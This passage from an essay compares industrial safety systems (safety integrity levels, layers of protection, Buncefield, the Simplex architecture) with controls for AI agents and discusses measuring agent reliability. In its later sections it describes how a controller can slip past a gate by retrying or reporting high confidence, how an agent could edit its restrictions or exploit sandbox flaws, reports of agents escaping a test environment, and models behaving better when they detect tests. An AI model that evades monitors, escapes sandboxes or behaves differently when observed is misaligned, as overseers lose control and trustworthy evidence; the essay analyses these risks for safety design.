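| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

(For systems that act more often, or continuously, IEC 61508 limits the rate of dangerous failures instead, from fewer than one in 100,000 hours at SIL 1 to fewer than one in 100 million hours at SIL 4.)

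The probability of failure covers the whole chain from sensor to valve. Suppose the sensor fails to respond 3 times in 1,000, the logic once in 10,000 and the valve 5 times in 1,000. The chain then fails about 8 times in 1,000, which is within SIL 2. Better logic would hardly change the total, because most failures come from the sensor and the valve.

Testing also affects the level. If a switch fails silently at a rate of *λ* a year, and staff test it every *T* years and repair any fault, it has on average been broken for half the interval by the time they find out. The probability of failure when needed is therefore roughly

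*P ≈ λ·T / 2*

With one silent failure per 100 years and a yearly test, this gives 0.005, or SIL 2. If staff test the same switch only every five years, it gives 0.025, or SIL 1. Under IEC 61511, a plant may not count on an ordinary control system to reduce accidents by more than a factor of 10, however sophisticated the system is, unless its makers built it to the safety standard.

### Multiplying the layers

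A plant usually has several protections against the same accident. Engineers estimate their combined effect with layer-of-protection analysis, which starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies by the probability that each protection fails. Take a pressure vessel whose controller lets the pressure climb too high once in ten years:

| Event | Frequency or probability | Time between events that get this far |
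|---|---|---|
| The controller lets the pressure climb | 0.1 a year | 10 years |
| The operator fails to respond to an alarm | 1 in 10 | 100 years |
| The trip fails | 1 in 100 | 10,000 years |
| The relief valve fails | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 years |

The vessel bursts with a frequency of

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year*

or once in a million years. No one could confirm such a figure by watching one vessel. It rests on failure records for each part and on the assumption that the parts fail independently.

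Now suppose that the controller, the alarm and the trip all read one pressure gauge, and that the initiating fault is the gauge sticking at a normal reading. The controller lets the pressure climb, the alarm stays silent and the trip does nothing. Only the relief valve remains, because the pressure itself pushes it open against a spring. The calculation becomes

*0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year*

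or one accident in a thousand years. Two of the three protections have disappeared, although each would still pass a test on its own. The result is poor even if the gauge causes only a tenth of the initiating faults. Those faults alone would burst the vessel about once in 10,000 years, a hundred times as often as the original estimate.

### Buncefield, 11 December 2005

Britain's largest peacetime fire broke out at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire after two protections failed. The official account, *Buncefield* (2011), is by the COMAH Competent Authority, which is made up of the two regulators that jointly oversee major industrial hazards in England and Wales.

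On the evening of 10 December, a pipeline began delivering unleaded petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. An automatic gauge displayed the level on a screen and could set off three alarms, each at a higher level. An independent switch with its own sensor, set above all three, should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck. The petrol kept rising, but the reading stayed below all three alarm levels, so none of those alarms sounded, and the independent switch also failed.

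At 5:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof, and a cloud of vapour spread until it was about 360 metres across. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

All three alarms depended on the gauge that had failed, so they were not separate layers of protection. Even when the gauge worked, they weren't reliable as extra protection, because supervisors used them to decide when to stop filling a tank and sometimes let the liquid rise past the highest alarm level.

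The switch failed for a different reason. To test it, a worker lifted a lever that simulated a full tank. The lever then had to return to the horizontal, where a padlock should have held it, because the switch did not work if the lever dropped any lower. The manufacturer had not explained this, and the installers seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, so they left it off. The formula for testing assumes that tests find faults and staff repair them, but at Buncefield a test could leave a working switch disabled.

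The gauge and the switch therefore failed for separate technical reasons, and a calculation that treated them as independent would have looked sound. But poor maintenance was a shared cause of failure, although it would not appear on a diagram of the equipment. The same contractor maintained both devices, and the same managers failed to keep track of their faults. The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, a rate of about 50 times a year. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and the operations manager did not know how often it stuck. A neighbouring petrol tank had operated for at least nine months without a switch of this kind.

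The Competent Authority concluded that protection against overfilling should be independent of everyday monitoring and should not rely on people responding to alarms. According to *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a task group of companies and regulators suggested layer-of-protection analysis as a more consistent way to decide how reliable a tank's protection must be. The method can reveal that a tank lacks a layer of protection, but someone still has to inspect the tank to notice that a padlock is missing.

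Attackers can also target the safety system itself. In 2017, intruders installed malware, now known as Triton, on the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The plant shut down, apparently because of a mistake in the intruders' code.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

A trip usually stops production. The Simplex architecture applies the same separation to control software, but it can keep the machine running. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, verified one takes over if the machine approaches an unsafe state. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the general principle in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

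*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that no one can prove always works and a slow one that has been proven correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, remove or change any item. A checker then tests whether the result is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

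A controller that acts on the physical world is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. But engineers can often work out whether the command is safe to try. They identify what Yang, Islam and colleagues call the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. The complex controller may do anything that keeps the machine inside that region.

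Take a tank 10 metres high, with the level rising by 0.1 metres a minute and an inlet valve that needs 5 minutes to close. Assuming the worst, that the full flow continues until the valve has shut, the level will rise another 0.5 metres after the order to close. The simple controller must therefore take over by

*10 − 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 metres*

If the software reads the level only once a minute, the level may rise another 0.1 metres between readings, so the takeover point drops to 9.4 metres. If the gauge may also be wrong by 5 centimetres, the point drops to 9.35 metres. The complex controller, whether it is a ten-line formula or a neural network that no one understands, can take any action below that level.

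The general argument has the same form. Let *R* be the recoverable region, *x* the present state, *a* the action that the complex controller proposes, and *f(x, a)* the state that would follow. The system allows *a* only if *f(x, a)* lies in *R*, and otherwise hands over to the simple controller. If the machine starts in *R*, this rule keeps it safe regardless of how the complex controller chooses *a*. Every action that passes the check leaves the machine in *R*, and when an action fails the check, the machine is still in *R*, where the simple controller can keep it safe.

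Simplex is the strongest support for the claim that control matters more than intelligence. A cap on orders limits how much a program can lose before someone stops it, but Simplex can rule out a specified accident while the complex controller keeps working. If the check and the simple controller are sound, the owner can replace the complex controller with a much more capable one without repeating the proof.

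Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary controller uses older control laws from the Boeing 747, which by then had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable. An aircraft can't be shut down in flight, so its safe fallback has to be a controller that can keep it flying.

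The guarantee covers only the dangers that engineers included when they defined the recoverable region. A controller could keep the tank below 9.5 metres and still mix two chemicals that react violently. The simple controller also needs to act in time. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) states that existing methods for designing backup controllers do not account for a deadline for correcting the machine's course.

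### When the guarantee survives a change of controller

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out what it takes for a guarantee of this kind to hold for any controller, including one that knows how the gate works and tries to get a dangerous action through. Their draft paper gives a bound on the probability of an accident over a whole run:

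*P(accident) ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η*

*Γ* is the probability that the machine's true state ever falls outside the range that its sensors indicate. *εₜ* is the probability that the gate miscalculates at step *t*, which the formula sums over all steps. *η* is the remaining probability that the engineers' safety case for the machine and its fallback is wrong. The formula has no term for the controller. If the gate uses a fixed calculation that engineers have proved correct, *εₜ* is zero and all the remaining risk lies in the sensors and the safety case.

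The bound requires that the controller have no other way to act on the machine. It also requires the gate to certify the whole set of permitted actions in advance, as the 9.5-metre limit does. Many gates for AI instead test each proposal as it arrives, and Wan and colleagues show why this is weaker. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of dangerous actions, and a controller makes a new proposal whenever the gate rejects one. If all its proposals are dangerous and the test's errors are independent, the probability that one gets through within *k* attempts is

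*1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ*

which is 40 per cent after 10 attempts and 92 per cent after 50. The controller does not need to be malicious for this to happen. Language-model agents routinely try something else after a refusal, so the error rate of a language-model filter for one action can greatly understate the risk over a whole task.

### AI in charge of real plant

Machine-learning systems have already controlled industrial equipment inside limits like these. In August 2018 Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind announced that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the best settings that met the operators' safety constraints. It discarded low-confidence actions. The local control system then checked each instruction against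 its own constraints, and if the AI failed or the operators switched it off, ordinary rules took over. Google reported energy savings of about 12 per cent at first and about 30 per cent after some months. In later trials with Trane, a maker of building-control systems, DeepMind and Google reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent at two commercial sites.

In early 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an AI system run part of a chemical plant for 35 days without a break. It controlled a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point. The AI had to keep the liquid level and product quality steady while making good use of waste heat, which operators had previously done by adjusting valves by hand. Yokogawa had first trained it on a simulator. ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, adopted the system permanently in 2023, after about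 a year of use. In 2025 Yokogawa announced that the oil company Aramco had begun using several such systems at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

These cases show that AI can run real equipment through existing controls and save energy. They provide less evidence about whether the barriers would hold against a bad controller, since neither company reported a barrier stopping the AI from doing something dangerous. The companies also measured their own results. The systems could adjust only certain equipment settings, so they were much more like the tank controller than an agent with a command line.

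Most research on language models in industrial plants has concerned advice. *ADMITBench* (2026) evaluates models on such advice. It treats the language model as an untrusted source of proposals and has a separate program judge whether each one is acceptable. But this evaluation does not provide the guarantee of a verified safety system.

### What standards and regulators advise

The international standards bodies have not yet settled how to certify AI for safety work. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A simple safety system around an AI controller is an example of the second case, which leaves the protection to familiar technology. TR 5469, still current in August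 2026, is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements.

ISO and the IEC began work on a successor, TS 22440, in May 2024. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is to contain requirements, and two further parts will offer guidance and examples. All three parts were still in development in January 2025. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope covers the same three cases and includes general advice on how security threats can affect safety.

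Governments have given more direct advice. In December 2025, the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which it wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, including the United States. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical processes. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, because they can be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

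They do not rule out AI elsewhere in a plant. They say predictive models are typical at the levels closest to the machinery, and language models in business systems, which may work on data exported from the plant. They recommend sending data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the plant's network. They also want operators to limit how much AI actively controls the process without a human in the loop, and to provide a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. One of their reasons is that when AI directly influences a process, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

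### Four conditions, and an agent

Simplex's guarantee holds only if the dynamics are known, the sensors are trustworthy, a safe state is reachable and the controller cannot alter its separation from the safety system. Plants do not always meet these conditions, and agents vary greatly in how far they meet them.

Knowing a machine's dynamics means knowing how an action will change its state. Even a tank's dynamics can change unexpectedly. Shortly before the Buncefield explosion, the flow in the pipeline feeding Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors knowing. If the flow into the 10-metre tank rose by the same proportion, the level would rise 0.8 metres while the valve closed, so a trip at 9.5 metres would come too late to prevent an overflow.

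When an agent works on a database, an engineer can sometimes test a command's effects instead of only predicting them. The agent can run the command on a copy, and a checker can inspect the result before anyone applies the command to the original. An email to a supplier cannot be tested this way, because its effects depend on the supplier, which cannot be copied.

Other agents also change the state. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. Suppose they have already spent $60,000, and each asks to spend another $30,000. Each request alone would bring the total to $90,000, so the gate approves both if it checks them before recording either. Together they bring the total to $120,000. A company can prevent this by handling requests one at a time and reserving the money as it approves each one,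 if all spending passes through the same gate.

The proof for Simplex does not depend on why a controller makes a mistake, so two recent arguments that the difficulty lies in the agent itself are not decisive. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats the adaptation of Simplex to agents as an open question because their failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored rules, not from broken hardware or explicit logic errors. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no one can list in advance all the ways an agent might fail. Someone does need to specify which states of the world are dangerous, however, and this is harder for agents than for tanks. A tank's rule can be as simple as "no more than 10 metres", but a rule for an agent such as "do not damage the company's reputation" leaves open which states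 count as damage.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) find the same problem in vehicles and drones. They recommend Simplex because it separates a controller's capability from its authority, but they consider the shortage of precise specifications a major obstacle. A computer cannot enforce even "maintain a safe distance" without details about the situation.

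Software can provide excellent sensors for some things. A bank balance is exact, and a log can record every command an agent runs. But a gate often cannot measure how much an action matters, such as whether the file an agent is about to delete is the only copy. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) takes up this problem and describes a gate for agents that change cloud computing systems. The gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but its judgement of whether a change makes sense is still probabilistic.

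Wan and colleagues prove that a gate cannot make up for missing information. Suppose an action is safe in one state and dangerous in another, and the gate's readings do not distinguish the two at all. If the gate allows the action at most 5 per cent of the time in the dangerous state, it can allow it at most 5 per cent of the time in the safe one. In general,

*α + β + δ ≥ 1*

where *α* is the probability that the gate permits something dangerous in the dangerous state, *β* the probability that it refuses the useful action in the safe state, and *δ* a measure from 0 to 1 of how well its information separates the two. An engineer can choose to permit only actions that are safe in both states, but an agent may then be unable to finish its job.

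Asking the agent for the missing information does not solve the problem, because the agent may be wrong, as Replit's agent was about restoring the deleted database. Wan and colleagues point out that if a gate skips its check whenever a controller reports high confidence, a hostile controller can avoid every check by always reporting high confidence.

An agent in a sandbox is easy to return to a safe state, because the operator can restore a saved version of everything in the sandbox. Outside a sandbox, halting an agent may leave a payment sent or a job half done, which is also a problem for kill switches.

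Sha calls this separation "protection", meaning that faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple one. The tank controller's only output is a valve position, so it could not disable the float switch however capable its software was. A coding agent, by contrast, produces software, and most of the barriers around it are also software. If it can run any command on a computer, it may be able to edit the file that restricts it, find a password that someone left there, or exploit a flaw in the sandbox. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026.

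A company can get closer to a plant's arrangement by running the gate on a separate machine, with passwords the agent never receives, and by having the bank or the database enforce the limits. The proof still holds if the agent has no way around the gate. But an agent that is better at finding flaws in software is more likely to find a way around, so for these agents the guarantee depends partly on capability.

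## Predictability in fixed, learned and adaptive systems

An order limit on a trading program or an automatic shutdown in a plant can work even if nobody can predict the system it constrains. But nobody can list every dangerous state for an agent that answers email or edits software, so its owner has to rely partly on knowing how it is likely to behave. The argument from existing automation rests on the assumption that people know how trading programs and plant controllers are likely to behave. Whether they do depends on what "predictable" means.

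### Three meanings of "predictable"

A machine is repeatable if the same input always gives the same output. It is derivable if an engineer can work out from its specification what it will do in an untested situation. It has a known failure rate if records or tests show how often it fails. Its owner also needs a limit on the damage each failure can do. A machine can have one of these properties without the others. A roulette wheel is not repeatable, but the casino knows precisely how often it will pay out, and a maximum bet limits the loss on each spin. A program that learned its rules from data may always give the same answer to the same question, even though nobody can predict its answer to a new one.

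The tank controller has all three properties. Its formula gives one valve opening for each reading, including readings that have never occurred. Records of sensors and valves show how often they fail, and the float switch limits the consequences when they do.

Trading programs are less predictable. A program with written rules will send the same orders if given the same data, although a real market never presents exactly the same data twice. Engineers can derive its orders from the code if they know which code is running. Knight's eighth server followed its instructions exactly, and anyone who had known that Power Peg was on it could have foreseen the flood of orders. A program's effect on prices is harder to derive, because other traders respond to its orders. Its failure rate is also harder to establish than a valve's, since firms often change their programs. The firm can still state with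 confidence a limit on the damage, because the pre-trade checks set one.

| System | Same input, same output | Derivable from a specification | Known failure rate and bounded damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank controller | Yes | Yes | Yes, from records of the parts and a separate trip |
| Trading program with written rules | Yes | Its orders, but not their effect on the market | Rate often unknown; limits bound the damage |
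| Trained model that no longer changes | Possible | No | Only through tests and outside limits |
| Language-model agent | Often not | No | Only through tests and outside limits |
| System that keeps learning in use | Only until it learns something new | No | Old tests gradually stop applying |

The premise that people accept automation because they can predict it fits automation in industrial plants better than automation in markets. Predicting an agent's behavior depends almost entirely on testing.

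### Measuring an agent's reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) aimed to judge agents by the standards of aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, where good average performance is not enough. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

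The agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed the format of the data that the tools returned. They asked each agent how confident it was after finishing, and had a language model look for broken rules in the record of its work. From all this they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

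| Group | What the metrics cover | Results as models advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four metrics) | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same | Little improvement; agents chose similar actions but varied the order |
| Robustness (three) | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models near the maximum on failures and formats; rewording still caused trouble for many |
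| Predictability (three) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right (discrimination), and a score that combines the two | Calibration clearly better; discrimination better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety (two) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are | Fewer breaches in the newest models; wrong charges and refunds the most common |

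The metric closest to repeatability is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the variance of its result is *p(1 − p)*, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

*1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²*

The score is 0.64 at *p* = 0.9 and 0 at *p* = 0.5. It is 1 for an agent that always succeeds and also for one that always fails, since its owner can learn to give that task to someone else. An agent with a 90 per cent success rate has only a 59 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row. Measuring the score over five attempts makes agents look a little more consistent than they are. A task with an even chance of success would score 0.2 on average rather than 0, because luck makes some results lopsided.

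Some of the inconsistency is deliberate, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. The researchers turned this randomness off wherever a model allowed it, and results still varied. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order may depend on how many other requests a server is handling. A tiny difference can change one word, and the rest of the task may then go differently.

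Overall, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Two OpenAI models on the project's results dashboard show the pattern. *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3 per cent and an outcome consistency of 0.795, and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 79.5 per cent and 0.829. The newer model failed about half as often, but its shortfall from perfect consistency shrank by only about a sixth. With five attempts at each task, a score of 0.829 means that roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tasks had mixed results. The newer model's confidence was more informative, with discrimination rising from 0.57 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. It broke rules in about 6 per cent of tasks, compared with 5 per cent for the older model, but 26 tasks are too few to read much into that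 difference.

Larger models tended to be better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but often no more consistent, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model knows more ways to solve a problem and so varies more between attempts. This is a limited form of the worry that capability undermines predictability. The effect also depends on the tasks, because a model that always solved every task would be perfectly consistent. They accept this but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that developers keep giving them harder tasks. The study is also limited because it used one software setup for each set of tasks and relied on a language model, which can make mistakes, to judge safety.

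In the blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the gap between capability and reliability may help explain why agents have had only gradual economic effects. That gap fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI as a normal technology that spreads slowly. The researchers finalised their metrics before running the experiments so that their expectations would not influence the choice. They also give reasons why they might be wrong, including that a straight line through their early results would reach full reliability in about three years. They doubt this projection because they expect the step from 90 to 99 per cent reliability to be about as hard as the step from 99 to 99.9.

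If they are right, reliability needs its own investment and does not automatically come with capability, which supports the weak reading of the control argument. But this also weakens the comparison with existing automation, because reactor protection systems must respond the same way every time and agents do not yet come close to that. The researchers conclude that an agent with a 90 per cent success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for one.

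### Random errors and consistent errors

A known failure rate does not show what the failures are like. An agent might make a different mistake each time or the same mistake every time, and these call for different controls. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two. Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times. If it picks the same wrong answer every time, the error is bias. If its answers scatter over the options, the error is variance. The researchers write

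*error = bias² + variance*

and call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, where all errors are consistent, to 1, where all of them are random.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about risky behaviour by AI. Across all tasks, errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so to check whether difficulty alone explained the result, the researchers split repeated attempts at the same question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, even though both halves had similar accuracy.

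The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as random or more random. This second trend was noisy, and the largest of these models had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small compared with leading systems. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and far more capable ones have appeared since.

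Random error can fall even as it becomes a larger share of total error. In a hypothetical example, a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.10, so its total error is 0.30 and its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is one third. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.04 has an incoherence of two thirds. Its failures are more erratic on average, but it has less than half the random error and a fifth of the total error.

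Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, controls designed for faulty machines would suit AI fairly well. Repetition can also reduce random errors. If an agent errs independently in 10 per cent of attempts, and software acts on the majority of three attempts, the error rate falls to 2.8 per cent. Hägele and colleagues found that combining answers in a similar way did reduce incoherence. But the software must compare the attempts before acting on any of them. This is easy when the attempts are exam answers, but impossible if the agent has already sent an email. Voting also doesn't correct mistakes caused by a bias that all three attempts share.

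The evidence for the wider forecast is weaker. The main measure requires a known correct answer, and an agent with a persistent wrong goal might still answer most exam questions correctly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face through a long series of connected steps, which random error would not produce.

### How many clean trials are enough

Rare failures are the hardest to measure. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean run, a statistician sets this chance to 5 per cent:

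*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000, the lowest rate in the range for the highest safety integrity level, takes 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 474,000 in total.

In one published test, agents made five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks, or 130 trials. By the formula, even an agent that had passed them all could still have a failure rate above 2 per cent, and that assumes repeated attempts at one task count as independent. Rabanser and colleagues think that agents doing high-stakes work alone need an accuracy of between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent before the unpredictability of the remaining errors stops mattering. Demonstrating that accuracy would take between 3,000 and 300,000 trials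 without a failure. An agent that pays 100 invoices a day would need more than eight years to complete 300,000.

Other industries also cannot demonstrate very low failure rates by testing alone. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, showing this by testing would require one aircraft to fly for more than 340,000 years without such a failure. Engineers therefore work out much of what they need to know through analysis. They require flight software to behave deterministically, analyse how each part can fail, and combine the probabilities of parts that fail independently, much as plant engineers do with layers of protection. Nobody can yet analyse a language model in this way, so its owner has less evidence to add to the test results.

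The trials must also resemble actual use. Rabanser and colleagues explain that the classical definition of reliability needs a clear idea of failure, a known mix of demands on the system and a fixed range of operating conditions. Agents often lack all three. An airline agent may give a customer the right refund after skipping an identity check, and its testers have to decide whether that is a failure. The agent may also encounter web pages and requests that no tester imagined, and the databases and tools it uses change. An engineer can list the flow rates that a tank might face, but 300,000 trials on last year's customers may be little help in predicting how an agent will handle a new kind of fraud.

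### Programs that learn in the market

A system that keeps learning is even harder to test, because its behaviour depends partly on the other systems it meets. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this in a simulated market where several traders have private information about an asset. A trader who buys heavily on good news pushes up the price and reveals the news, so all the informed traders would earn more if each one held back. When they compete, they normally don't hold back, because each can gain by trading a little more than the others.

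The study first worked out in theory when such traders could collude, then replaced them with reinforcement-learning programs, which try actions, record the profit and increasingly repeat whatever has earned the most. The programs came to earn, and kept earning, more than they would have under competition. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

In the 2023 version of their study, Dou, Goldstein and Ji describe two mechanisms. One is a threat of punishment. If prices suggest that somebody has traded aggressively, the programs respond aggressively, and all of them earn less. The other is biased learning, in which the programs learn the same distorted lessons from trial and error and settle on cautious trading without any threat.

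In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. His objection may matter a great deal in court, but it matters less for predictability, because the effect on prices is the same whatever anyone calls the programs' conduct. An engineer who read one program's code would find a rule for learning from profits and nothing about cooperation. Pre-trade checks would not help either, because they stop excessive orders and these programs cause harm by trading cautiously.

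A simulation that the European Central Bank published in May 2026 shows a different failure. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, compared learning programs with language models as investors in a fund. Their working paper, *Ex Machina*, sets out the details. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them must decide whether to withdraw their money early or stay. Withdrawing pays 1. If *W* others withdraw, staying pays

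*2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)*

where *θ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. The factor 1.25 reflects the fund's losses when it has to sell assets in a hurry. At *θ* = 0.7, staying pays 1.40 if nobody else withdraws but only 0.92 if all the other 29 do. The best decision therefore depends on what the others decide. Below 0.5 it is always better to withdraw, and above about 0.77 it is always better to stay.

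The learning programs trained over 500,000 rounds. In one version of the game, the fund sometimes failed completely and paid nothing to those who had stayed. *θ* was the probability that the fund survived, and the average payoff was the same as before. Investors who care only about the average payoff should therefore have behaved as they would without this risk. Instead, the programs all withdrew even when the fund was in good condition and they would have earned more by staying.

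The researchers explain this with the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. After each round, a program moves its estimate of an action's value one tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. Suppose *θ* is 0.9 and everyone else withdraws. Staying then pays 1.31 if the fund survives, and 1.18 on average. Two failures in a row reduce an accurate estimate of 1.18 to 0.95, below the certain payoff of 1 from withdrawing. The program switches to withdrawing and, except for occasional experiments, no longer gets the good results that would correct its estimate. The outcome is bad for all the programs, unlike in Dou and colleagues' market, where the learning programs reached one that was profitable for all of them.

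The investors were copies of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, with the randomness in its word choice set to zero. They never withdrew when the fund was strong, despite the risk of complete failure. In the middle range, however, identical models with identical instructions made different decisions. Their written reasoning showed that they had formed different beliefs about what the others would do, because the instructions gave no reason to expect one outcome over the other. Giving each model slightly different private information about the fund made their beliefs and decisions more alike.

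These small artificial games cannot show how often such things happen in real markets, but they do show that a common way of testing, running a single copy alone, can miss problems. When Anand and colleagues tested each kind of investor alone and without the risk of complete failure, both kinds behaved largely as theory predicts, so a firm that ran only this test would have found nothing wrong. The problems appeared when 30 copies acted together, and for the learning programs only after a run of bad luck.

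### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a tank controller, a language model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. The training greatly reduced this behaviour. But the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found evidence that this belief made them behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model takes a situation to be real.

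The clean-trial formula can show how much this matters. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests provide information about ordinary use, so after *n* trials without a failure the bound becomes

*p ≈ 3 / ((1 − r) × n)*

If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests, 300,000 clean trials support a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, not 1 in 100,000. If it recognises all of them, the trials set no bound on the failure rate. The tester usually doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognises. Searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests gives only a rough estimate, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

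A machine needs no great intelligence to behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected laboratory emissions tests and run the full pollution controls only during them. Its engineers had written that software deliberately, whereas a language model may learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use during training without anyone intending it. Researchers had found the excess pollution by measuring cars on the road. Developers of agents can similarly build tests from records of real work, or check a sample of what an agent does in ordinary use. A more capable model may be better at noticing the remaining differences between tests and real work, so testers have to keep making their tests more realistic.

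### Opaque drugs and opaque employees

One objection to treating AI like other automation is that nobody understands how it reaches its decisions. An engineer can explain every movement of the tank's valve, but a language model's output comes from billions of numbers that no one wrote. Anand and colleagues note that people often call these models black boxes and that other researchers consider their opacity an important source of risk. Reading the model's written reasoning, as Anand and colleagues did, helps somewhat, but it may not accurately describe what produced the decision.

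The usual reply is that people already rely on things they cannot explain. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and managers hire accountants without being able to see how they think. Regulators judge drugs by trials, and firms judge accountants by references, small assignments and audits. On this view, AI should be judged the same way, and requiring it to explain every decision would hold it to a standard that medicine and ordinary business do not meet.

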